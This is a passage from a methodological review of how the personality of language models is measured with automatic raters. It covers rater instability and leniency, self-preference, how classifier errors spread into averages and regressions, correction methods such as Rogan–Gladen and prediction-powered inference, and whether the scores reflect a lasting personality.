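A language model's ratings can agree with people's and still be unstable. When the team reversed the rating scale in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's scores stayed mostly the same, with a weighted kappa of 0.877. Llama 3's kappa was 0.279, although its scores had correlated with those of the three people at 0.75 or more. Comparing a model's ratings with people's using only one version of the prompt can miss this instability.

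### Four components instead of five

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the scores separate the Big Five by giving GPT-4-Turbo 250 system prompts. Each combined one of ten short life stories with one trait at one of five levels. GPT-4-Turbo then rated its own answers. The ratings were consistent across the items for each trait, with Cronbach's alpha between 0.87 and 0.94.

The team then used principal component analysis, which finds groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, and got four groups rather than five. Agreeableness and extraversion each had their own group, neuroticism shared one with several conscientiousness items, and openness shared one with the remaining conscientiousness items. A question about producing novel and surprising responses had a loading (its correlation with the component) of 0.82 on the openness group. A question about checking for factual errors,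 written to measure conscientiousness, also had a loading of 0.82 on that group.

Zheng and colleagues regard the overlap as normal for language and still consider the questionnaire valid, but the result is poor evidence of discriminant validity. The prompts may have contributed to the overlap, because those for low openness told the model it was "unintelligent" and "unanalytical", and such a character would plausibly check fewer facts. GPT-4-Turbo might also have given good-sounding answers high scores on every trait. Human ratings of the same replies would help separate these two explanations.

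*The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study by Zierahn and colleagues that tested LMLPA and a similar questionnaire. The items' content matched the traits well, but the five-factor structure again did not appear.

In a final test, models received prompts for each trait level from 1 to 5. The scores mostly rose with the level but were rarely at the extremes. Models told to be very disagreeable usually scored 2 or 3 for agreeableness. Zheng and colleagues suspect that safety training kept the models polite, but a lenient rater would produce the same result.

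### Letting the rater abstain

In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) prompted four models to show a trait at a given level while answering questions about preferences and opinions. GPT-4o, the rater, then listed clues in each answer, explained its reasoning and chose either a score from −2 to 2 or "Nondistinguishable". The researchers instructed it to abstain unless the text contained convincing evidence.

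Eight annotators scored about 288 of the texts under the same instructions, with three annotators per text. The table compares GPT-4o's scores with theirs. The first F1 score covers only whether the text shows the trait at all, and the second covers the choice between low, middle, high and nondistinguishable.

| Trait | F1, trait visible or not | F1, four categories | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
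| Openness | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Agreeableness | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Neuroticism | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.77 |

The error for neuroticism is very large. If people's scores were spread evenly over the five levels, choosing a level at random would give an average error of 1.6. Texts that either GPT-4o or the annotators, but not both, called nondistinguishable may have inflated the error, depending on how they were counted. The annotators also agreed with each other least on neuroticism, but their agreement was nearly as low on extraversion, where GPT-4o did much better.

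Nearly half of the texts written to show a level of neuroticism had no detectable sign of it. A rater that couldn't abstain would have had to make up scores for them. But abstaining creates a selection problem. If a model told to be anxious writes 20 replies, of which eight sound very anxious and 12 show nothing, averaging only the scored replies gives it the maximum score, the same as a model that sounds very anxious in all 20. The average therefore has to be reported with the share of replies that received a score, which is 40% for the first model and 100% for the second.

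### Interviewing models that play a role

In *InCharacter*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) interview models that play fictional characters, instead of having them fill in a questionnaire, and use a separate rater to score the answers. In a sample command from the *InCharacter* code, GPT-3.5 plays the character Hutao in an interview based on the BFI, and GPT-4 is the evaluator. Characters have an advantage over ordinary chatbots as test cases because readers who know them can say what the profile should look like.

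Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) used real people as a similar standard in *InterviewSim*. They had GPT-4.1 answer questions as each of 100 public figures and compared its answers with what those people had said in real interviews. Three language models separately judged both sets of answers as low, neutral or high on each trait. A perfect match scores 100%, and a difference of one level on one trait lowers the score by 10 percentage points.

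| What GPT-4.1 received | GPT-4o as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person's name | 71.0 | 71.8 | 79.4 |
| 1,000 earlier answers in date order | 75.6 | 70.2 | 69.8 |
| 100 earlier answers relevant to the question | 78.4 | 75.6 | 84.0 |

All three judges rate the match higher with 100 relevant answers than with the name alone. They disagree about the 1,000 answers, which improve the match by 4.6 points according to GPT-4o and worsen it by 9.6 according to Gemini, so a study with only one judge could have reported either result. Li and colleagues validated the personality judgments by comparing profiles from different interviews with the same person. The profiles matched at 89.4%, which shows that the judgments are stable but not that they are accurate.

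*Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) compares language-model raters with a small group of people. Observer models talked with a subject model and then filled in the fifty-item IPIP questionnaire about it. Sixteen people read such dialogues and filled in the same questionnaire. For every trait and type of model, the observer models' ratings were closer to the human ratings than the subject models' self-reports were. The finding is preliminary because there were only sixteen human raters.

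### Leniency and changes of rater

Raters can agree on the order of what they rate and still give very different scores. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), 34 language models rated how socially attractive 12 fictional people were. The models' average ratings ranged from 3.87 to 5.09, yet the average rank correlation between two models was 0.951, and most models gave nearly the same ratings when asked again. The high agreement on order is unsurprising because the profiles were designed to be clearly attractive, mixed or unattractive, and so differed much more than replies from rival chatbots do.

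A difference of 1.22 points between raters would obscure most differences between subject models. If a study scores one chatbot this year and its successor next year, and the provider replaces the model behind the rater in between, the apparent change in personality may come entirely from the replacement.

Keeping a fixed set of replies and scoring it with both raters reveals the shift. If the old rater gives the set a mean of m₁ and a standard deviation of s₁, and the new one m₂ and s₂, a new score x corresponds to

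m₁ + (s₁ / s₂) × (x − m₂)

on the old scale. With means of 4.1 and 3.6 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.0, a new score of 4.4 becomes 4.5. The standard deviations matter because raters also differ in how widely they spread their scores. In the study of social attraction, they ranged from 1.10 to 2.41. The conversion can't repair a change in what the rater responds to, such as a new dislike of exclamation marks. An open-weight rater avoids the problem as long as researchers keep using the same version.

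Some researchers write prompts that try to prevent lenient scoring. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) gives the rater a description of what each score means and requires it to quote three to five passages as evidence. Before giving a fairly high score, the rater must look for signs that the answer does not deserve one, and it must not reward length or vivid writing. The final score is the mean of three separate calls to the same model, so any leniency the calls share remains. Such instructions may work only partly, as they did when Harbison and Goel told a model to ignore topics.

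### Longer replies and familiar prose

Contreras's study gives the best evidence on how language-model raters compare with human raters when scoring many different models. Twenty-five models each answered 20 everyday prompts five times. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the 2,500 replies on five qualities that Contreras had derived from models' descriptions of their own behaviour, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. The table shows the correlations between average human and automatic ratings across the 25 models. The last column divides each correlation by the square root of the reliability of the human averages, to estimate the correlation without random error in the human ratings.

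| Quality | Correlation | Reliability of human averages | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Deference | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Guardedness | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

Noise in the human ratings could explain much of the disagreement on every quality except deference. The corrected values are rough, since even before correction the correlation for responsiveness has a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.86. These qualities are not the Big Five, though rating them is a similar task.

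Language models' ratings can correlate highly with people's even when the two respond to different things. The language models' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, while people's correlated at 0.44. People apparently noticed something besides length, such as unnecessary disclaimers. In a Big Five study, a rater that relies on length could mistake a long-winded model for a sociable one.

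Language-model raters may also favor text like their own. Contreras let no model rate replies from its own provider, a sensible precaution that also prevents the study from measuring this bias. The bias may extend across providers if language models share a standard of responsiveness that differs from people's. Consistent with this, models' own descriptions of their responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the automatic ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. Contreras treats this result as suggestive, because it comes from 25 models and a single test with p = 0.04.

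*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared two ways of getting models to write advice in other languages, and tested whether the results held when the rater changed from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 5. The two raters agreed on the direction of 12 of 13 overall effects, and agreed equally well on replies GPT-4o had written. This suggests that changing the rater makes little difference to the direction of effects, but it is weaker evidence against self-preference because each comparison is between two sets of replies from the same model. If GPT-4o raised the score of every reply it wrote by half a point, the increase would cancel out.

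To measure self-preference, two models have to rate each other's replies as well as their own. Suppose GPT gives GPT's replies 4.4 for agreeableness and Claude's 4.0, while Claude gives them 4.1 and 4.2. The estimate is

((4.4 − 4.0) − (4.1 − 4.2)) / 2 = 0.25 points per rater.

General leniency and any real difference between the replies both cancel out. The result is an average for the two raters, so finding out which of them is biased requires human ratings.

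People also provide the usual standard for raters. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how users evaluate language models, found that its automatic judge agreed with people about as closely as they agreed with one another, and that both kinds of agreement were lower on open-ended tasks. But the study compared the judge with the consensus of three people, and compared the people with one another in pairs. A consensus is less noisy than a single rating, so equal figures mean that the judge is somewhat worse than a person. For example, if pairs of people correlate at 0.5, a judge as good as a person should correlate at 0.61 with the average of three.

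### Two kinds of rater on the same replies

Comparisons between two language-model raters are fairly common. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini to score the same dialogues on the Big Five. Their scores showed moderate to strong agreement across 54 combinations of personality, role and style. As the paper notes, this agreement does not make the scores equivalent to human judgments.

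Few studies compare different kinds of rater. The LMLPA study did so on 44 replies. Jayakumar, Dash and Mukherjee (2025) compared a classifier trained on Reddit comments, a Gemini model and a human linguist in *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness*. They prompted GPT-4o mini to be an introverted or an extroverted expert on Matthew Arnold's poem "Dover Beach", prepared 94 questions for it, and had the three raters assess the answers.

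Both automatic raters scored the two experts as mostly introverted. The trained classifier gave the extroverted expert the lower extraversion score, although that expert's answers were longer and full of emojis. The linguist, however, judged that most conversations showed the intended personality.

Jayakumar and colleagues blame the Reddit data, which contain 7,134 introverted users and only 1,920 extraverted ones. A well-calibrated yes-or-no classifier trained on these users would give a text with no evidence either way a 21% probability of extraversion, or 1.85 on the 1-to-5 scale. Dividing the classifier's odds of extraversion by the odds in the training data corrects for this. The correction would raise a reply's probability from 40% to 71%, and its score from 2.6 to 3.8. But it assumes that half of all chatbots are extraverted, and nobody knows the true share.

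Another explanation is that the classifier's five trait scores add up to 1, as in the pipeline's single-label mode, so the extroverted expert's high openness score may have lowered its extraversion score.

Gemini had to label every answer introverted or extroverted. Its most common reason for a label was that the answer gave a detailed explanation, which was the expert's job. The linguist found "no personality mark" in some of the same answers, and an option to abstain would have suited those better.

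No published study seems to have used an entailment classifier, a trained classifier and a language-model rater to score replies from many models and then compared the resulting profiles. In an affordable experiment, forty subject models could answer 25 open questions twice each, for 2,000 replies. All three kinds of rater, including language models from at least two companies, would score every reply on all five traits. Three people would also score 15 random replies from each subject model without knowing which model wrote them.

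The analysis should compare the models' average scores separately for each trait, because raters can agree on individual replies mostly because the questions differ. It also needs many models. With ten models, a correlation of 0.6 between two raters has a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.89, and with 40 the interval is still 0.35 to 0.77. If the entailment classifier ranked the models much as people do, its low cost and repeatable output would be reasons to prefer it. If only the language-model raters matched people's rankings, older zero-shot profiles would need rescoring, which is possible only where researchers kept the replies.

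## How classifier errors spread into averages, differences and correlations

A profile averages scores over many replies, which removes only the errors that cancel out. The remaining errors change the trait scores, the differences between models and the correlations with other measures, in ways that simple formulas can predict.

### Averages and differences

In the simplest case, every reply is truly high or truly low on a trait. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of truly high replies that it labels high, and its specificity is the share of truly low replies that it labels low. If θ is the true share of high replies, the share that the classifier labels high is

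observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The observed rate of high replies includes both high replies that the classifier labels correctly and low replies that it mistakes for high ones. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.6, a subject model with a true rate of 0.5 has an observed rate of 0.60. A model with a true rate of 0.7 has an observed rate of 0.68, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08.

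The errors multiply every true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.4 here. This quantity, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that gives every reply the same label.

The errors also shift the level of the scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The classifier above overstates true rates below two-thirds and understates those above it.

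### Errors that differ between models

If the classifier makes the same errors for every subject model and J is above zero, the models still stay in the right order. Differential error, which varies from model to model, can change the order. In the table, model B has the same true rate of extraverted replies as model A but pads its replies with chatty phrases, which lowers the classifier's specificity on them to 0.4. Sensitivity is 0.8 throughout. A high label counts as 5 and a low label as 1.

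| Subject model | True rate | Specificity | Observed rate | True score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 3.40 |
| B (wordier) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 3.00 | 3.80 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 3.80 | 3.72 |

Models A and B are equally extraverted, but the classifier scores B 0.4 points higher. It also scores B above C, although C's true score is 0.8 points higher than B's.

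Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this when Mistral Large judged the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Mistral's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw judgments put it 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 17.3 points. Personality profiles have no answer key to check against, so a similar reversal in one could easily go unnoticed.

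In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often annotation errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 social science tasks, such as judging whether sentences in party manifestos are economically left-wing or right-wing. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each model's labels.

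GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and failed to show 32% of the differences found with the human labels. When GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, its size was still wrong by about 40% on average. Overall, the larger models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases and the smallest in 50%, with false alarms and missed or reversed differences weighted equally.

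Newer models probably make fewer errors than these, but in one task even labels with an F1 score of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

The choice of rater therefore affects the result. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing an annotating model as implicitly choosing an error profile. Researchers can also choose one deliberately to get the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a statistically significant result.

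### Why more replies do not remove the bias

An ordinary error bar covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of replies. Model A's true score is 3.0, but the classifier's average approaches 3.4 as replies are added. With 30 independent replies, a typical 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 4.1 and includes the true score. With 3,000, it runs from 3.33 to 3.47 and excludes the true score, because more replies narrow the interval without correcting the classifier's bias.

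*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which significance tests on a judge's raw scores were most likely to give false positives when several common statistics rated the judge's agreement with people "almost perfect". This may be because a judge with little random error produces narrow error bars, which make even a small bias look significant.

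Running the same prompt again also adds less information than the number of replies suggests. Karra and colleagues' 300 continuations per trait came from only ten statements, and replies to the same statement tend to resemble each other. If two replies to the same prompt have a correlation of r, then k prompts with m runs each are worth about

k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent replies. With r = 0.3, the 300 continuations are worth 31 independent ones. An interval that ignores the repetition is about three times too narrow. Even an unlimited number of runs would be worth only 33 independent replies, so a study that needs more precision needs more prompts.

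The bootstrap can produce a suitable interval. The researcher draws prompts at random, with replacement, recalculates the trait score from all the replies to those prompts, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the resulting scores shows how much the score depends on the choice of prompts. Fiedler recommends resampling whatever unit the study design is based on and keeping answers paired when two models have answered the same items. A claim about these ten statements alone would need a narrower interval, because the choice of statements would no longer add uncertainty.

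### When one error affects several traits

One feature of a text can change several trait scores at once. Suppose warm wording, such as thanks and encouragement, affects a classifier's scores for agreeableness, extraversion and emotional stability. The table shows how many points each score rises when a subject model is one standard deviation higher on a true trait or in the warmth of its wording.

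| Observed score | True agreeableness | True extraversion | True emotional stability | Warm wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Extraversion | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Emotional stability | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If the three true traits and warm wording are all unrelated across the subject models, each observed score has a variance of 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. Any two scores have a covariance of 0.3² = 0.09, which comes entirely from warm wording. The correlation between them is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, although the true correlation is zero.

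Warm wording raises the averages too. If a typical chat assistant's wording is two standard deviations warmer than neutral prose, all three scores rise by 0.6 points. An assistant at the midpoint, 3, on all three traits would score 3.6 on each and look well-adjusted, like the NLI models that Pellert and colleagues tested.

The three scores aren't enough to work out four unknowns, so correcting for the leakage requires a separate measure of warm wording. Even with that measure, subtracting the effect of warmth could remove some genuine agreeableness, because agreeable writers may use warmer words.

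Human raters have a related problem, the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for it in 12 language models that scored essays on several qualities. The raw scores for different qualities correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but this is weak evidence of a halo because good essays tend to be good in several ways. A stricter statistic used only what remained after a statistical model had accounted for overall differences between essays. It averaged 0.26 across the models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

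A common precaution is to have the rater judge one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main tests, so that one score cannot influence the next. Warm wording can still raise all the scores, and the same can happen with an entailment classifier in multi-label mode.

### Correlations with behaviour

Random errors weaken correlations. Suppose researchers want to know whether extraverted replies get more answers from users. If the classifier's errors have nothing to do with the users' behaviour, they multiply the true correlation by

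J × √(θ × (1 − θ) / (p × (1 − p))),

where p is the observed rate. For model A's replies, this factor is 0.41, so a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.20.

The correlation between observed rates and behaviour across subject models, however, is unaffected by classifier errors if the error rates are the same for every model and there are enough replies per model. Equal error rates make the observed rates lie on a straight line when plotted against the true ones, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

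Classifier error rates that vary between models weaken the correlation between trait scores and behaviour. Suppose the models' true trait rates have a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.5. Multiplying by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.4 reduces that standard deviation to 0.02 in the observed rates. If specificity also varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.05, it adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.025, more than the trait itself contributes. A true correlation of 0.60 with behaviour would then appear as about 0.37.

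TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) explain in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that in a regression with several explanatory variables, or in a logistic regression, even random classifier errors can exaggerate an effect, and systematic errors can distort it in any direction. Researchers sometimes assume that errors can only hide a relationship, which is true of random errors in a linear regression with one explanatory variable.

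Their example applies Perspective, a widely used classifier of toxic comments, to 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. In a regression on Perspective's labels, the number of likes had a small negative effect on toxicity. The same regression on human labels showed no detectable effect.

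Reply length could create a similar false result in a personality study. If users find long replies more helpful and the classifier scores those replies as more extraverted, extraversion will seem to predict helpfulness even if the two are unrelated.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies that used trained text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported measures of the classifier's performance, such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

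### Correcting for known error rates

Researchers can estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people score some of the replies, and then solve the first formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It turns model A's observed rate of 0.60 back into 0.5 and model C's 0.68 back into 0.7.

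The correction makes the result less precise, because dividing by J also magnifies every random error. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J².

Here n is the number of replies that only the classifier has scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of truly low and truly high replies in the hand-scored set. The three terms cover the uncertainty in the observed rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. With J = 0.4, dividing by J² multiplies their sum by 6.25.

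Hand-scoring replies from one subject model and using the resulting error rates for all the others saves work. Lee and colleagues show that the correction can carry over to a different set of texts if the classifier's errors depend only on the true label. Wordy replies break this condition. Applying model A's error rates to model B gives

(0.70 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.4 = 0.75,

which is a score of 4.0. The false gap between A and B grows from 0.4 points before the correction to 1.0 afterwards.

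In Fiedler's biology example, correcting with shared error rates moved Gemma from 12.7 to 33.0 points behind Qwen, a confident but wrong result. Estimating the error rates separately for each model avoided that mistake, but the resulting interval ran from 63.5 points behind Qwen to 52.8 points ahead.

Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models, but passing this check does not guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, J did not differ significantly between the two models, and they were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

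### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. In prediction-powered inference, people score a random sample of each model's replies, and the researcher subtracts the classifier's average error in that sample:

corrected score = classifier's mean over the other replies − mean of (classifier's score − human score) in the sample.

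If the classifier gives model B a mean of 3.8 and scores the sampled replies 0.8 points higher on average than people do, the corrected mean is 3.0. This correction works for scores between 1 and 5 as well as for high and low labels.

A refined version, PPI++, controls how much the classifier contributes:

corrected score = human mean in the sample + λ × (classifier's mean over the other replies − classifier's mean in the sample).

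Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the classifier. The researcher chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a poor classifier gets little weight.

The table applies variance formulas from Lee and colleagues and from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to a subject model with a true score of 3.0. People score 200 replies, half of them truly high, and the classifier alone scores another 3,000. All replies are independent. The weak classifier has the sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.6 used above, and the accurate one has 0.95 and 0.90.

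| Method | Weak classifier: bias | Weak classifier: standard error | Accurate classifier: bias | Accurate classifier: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | +0.40 | 0.04 | +0.10 | 0.04 |
| Human scores alone | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Rogan–Gladen | about 0 | 0.33 | about 0 | 0.10 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| PPI++ | about 0 | 0.13 | about 0 | 0.08 |

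With the weak classifier, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less than half as precise as averaging the 200 human scores alone, and even PPI++ is only slightly more precise than that average. With the accurate classifier, PPI++ with 200 human scores is as precise as averaging about 620 human scores. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

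As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that an automatic judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation is 0.17 for the weak classifier and 0.72 for the accurate one. In Zheng and colleagues' test of BART, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, though pooling the five traits may have inflated these values.

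Correction can also be inaccurate when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

### Correcting a regression

Researchers often want to relate trait scores to other variables, such as the length of a reply or the company that made the model. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this purpose. It has three steps:

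1. People score a random sample of replies. Every reply must have a known chance of selection above zero.
2. A statistical model learns to predict the human score from the classifier's score and other information, such as length. The prediction for each reply comes from a model trained on other replies.
3. The regression uses the prediction for each reply that nobody scored by hand. For a hand-scored reply, it uses prediction + (human score − prediction) / chance of selection.

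Suppose people score 200 of 3,000 replies, so each reply has a 1 in 15 chance of selection. If the prediction for one of those 200 is 4 and the human score is 3, the corrected value is 4 + 15 × (3 − 4) = −11. No trait score can be that low, but the difference is multiplied by 15 because the reply also represents 14 others that nobody checked. Across all the replies, these corrections remove the bias on average, even if the predictions are poor.

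The sample has to be random because, if people score only the replies that look odd, the classifier's errors on those replies will not be typical of the rest. Researchers can still select long replies more often than short ones, as long as they record each reply's chance of being selected.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. On one of the real datasets they tested, which was about misinformation, a language model's labels were 78% accurate, and intervals based on those labels alone contained the true rate in 0.6% of trials. When they used 100 human labels to correct the estimates, the intervals contained the true rate in 96% of trials.

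The typical error with the correction was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, where the language model was only 57% accurate, the correction reduced the error from 5.0 to 4.9 points.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues instead model the errors directly, letting the chance of each classifier label depend on the true label and the other variables. Of the four corrections they compared, only this one worked in all four simulated scenarios, but it requires the researcher to specify correctly what the errors depend on.

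Baumann and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about corrections. Design-based supervised learning and a related method greatly reduced false positives, but the share of real differences they missed was up to 60 percentage points higher than in uncorrected analyses. On average, analysing only 1,000 human labels led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used language models' labels, though about 20% were still wrong.

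These results fit the table above, in which a weak classifier adds little to a sample of human scores. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also advise researchers to try hand-scoring first, since the human scores may be enough to answer the question. If they aren't, they can be used to correct for the classifier's errors.

### How many human scores a study needs

The number of hand-scored replies needed depends on the size of the difference and the quality of the classifier. Suppose two subject models differ by half a point on a trait, each reply counts as either 1 or 5, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Without a classifier, they need about 250 hand-scored replies per model. With PPI++ and 3,000 automatic scores per model, they need about 210 with the weak classifier in the table and about 75 with the accurate one.

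Human scores on the full scale vary less than this. If their standard deviation is 1 point instead of 2, a quarter as many replies are enough, provided the classifier tracks the human scores equally well. The replies should come from many prompts, because repeated answers to a few prompts are not independent. Arawjo's software needs at least 15 human labels to give results.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can require many more labels. Lee and colleagues give an example with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 0.1 wide, or 0.4 points on the 1-to-5 scale. But the observed rate there is 0.3, which corresponds to a true rate of zero, so the interval can extend in only one direction. With an observed rate of 0.5, an interval that narrow would require nearly 900 labels under their variance formula, even with unlimited automatic scores.

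Each subject model needs its own hand-scored replies, because a small sample can easily miss a difference in error rates between models. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses a chi-squared test to check whether a language model's errors vary between groups of human raters, and the same test can compare subject models. But with 75 hand-scored replies per model, half of them truly low, the test would detect a difference between specificities of 0.6 and 0.4 less than half the time, so a non-significant result is a poor reason to use the same error rates for both models.

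### When human raters disagree

Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the correct label or settle their disagreements by a fixed rule. TeBlunthuis and colleagues provisionally assume that human annotators make no errors. Neither assumption suits personality scoring, because two careful readers can disagree about how extraverted a reply is.

Noisy human labels affect each correction differently. Suppose people mislabel 10% of replies at random, and researchers use replies from model A to estimate the classifier's error rates. The researchers will count some of the labeling mistakes as classifier errors, so they will estimate its sensitivity as 0.76 instead of 0.80 and its specificity as 0.56 instead of 0.60. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives model C a rate of 0.75 instead of the true rate of 0.70.

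Prediction-powered inference gives 0.66. This is also wrong, but it has a clear meaning as an estimate of the rate the human raters would have reported if they had labelled every reply.

With a fixed number of ratings, the average is usually more precise if raters score many replies once each than if they score a few replies several times. Some replies still need two or more raters to measure how much raters disagree. Several raters should share each subject model's replies, since one lenient rater could otherwise make that model look more agreeable than the others.

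Baumann and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much people agree on a task and the risk of drawing wrong conclusions from language models' labels, so high human agreement doesn't show that an automatic rater is safe to use.

The choice of raters can also affect the result. In one dataset in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations*, a language model's labels differed from 38% of those given by Black evaluators and from 23% to 30% of those given by other ethnic groups, but these differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If people from different backgrounds do read a reply differently, a corrected trait score reflects how the recruited raters read it, and other raters might produce a different profile.

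All of these methods correct a classifier's scores towards human judgments of the text, but those judgments may not reflect the trait. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a language model score 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation for concern about AI safety, concern about rights and support for explainable AI. Five repeated runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations above 0.99, but the scores correlated at 0.03 to 0.18 with survey answers from the same organisations and individuals.

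Business associations expressed more concern in their submissions than in the survey, perhaps because they were writing for a public audience. Human readers might well have scored the submissions much as the language model did. If so, correcting the model's scores with human labels would not have removed the gap between the submissions and the survey.

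## Whether the scores measure a personality

If a classifier gave high extraversion scores to exactly those replies that careful human readers found extraverted, its scores would describe the texts accurately. They might still not describe the model that wrote the texts, and improving the classifier wouldn't show whether they do.

### Tone, character or lasting tendency

A chatbot might answer a request for weekend ideas with "Invite everyone you know!" and score 4.6 for extraversion. That score could describe the tone of the reply, the character the prompt led the model to play, or a lasting tendency of the model.

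| What the score describes | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the text | Readers would call this reply extraverted | Agreement with human ratings of the same text |
| Character called up by the prompt | The model keeps writing this way while the same instructions are in place | Similar scores across tasks under one prompt, and different scores under another |
| Lasting tendency of the model | The model writes this way more than other models do, across prompts | Stable differences between models, and prediction of behaviour in other tasks |

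A company that wants to know whether its support chatbot sounds curt only needs to measure tone. But a claim that one model is more agreeable than another is justified only if the difference reflects a lasting tendency, because users will write prompts that the study never tried.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a personality. *Personality testing of large language models* quotes a definition of it as a "relatively stable, consistent, and enduring internal characteristic" that observers infer from behaviour. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, define it as an enduring pattern of behaviour and language, without requiring an internal characteristic. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* instead uses the term "personality expression", meaning statistical regularities in a model's output.

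Pellert and colleagues, who gave questionnaires to NLI models, take a similarly modest view. They say that models acquire traits only "metaphorically speaking", by learning from text that carries the personalities of its many human authors. They thus avoid any claim about a model's inner life, but they expect the learned patterns to affect what a model writes in other tasks, which researchers can test. If the patterns have no such effect, the metaphor is of little use.

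### Prompted characters

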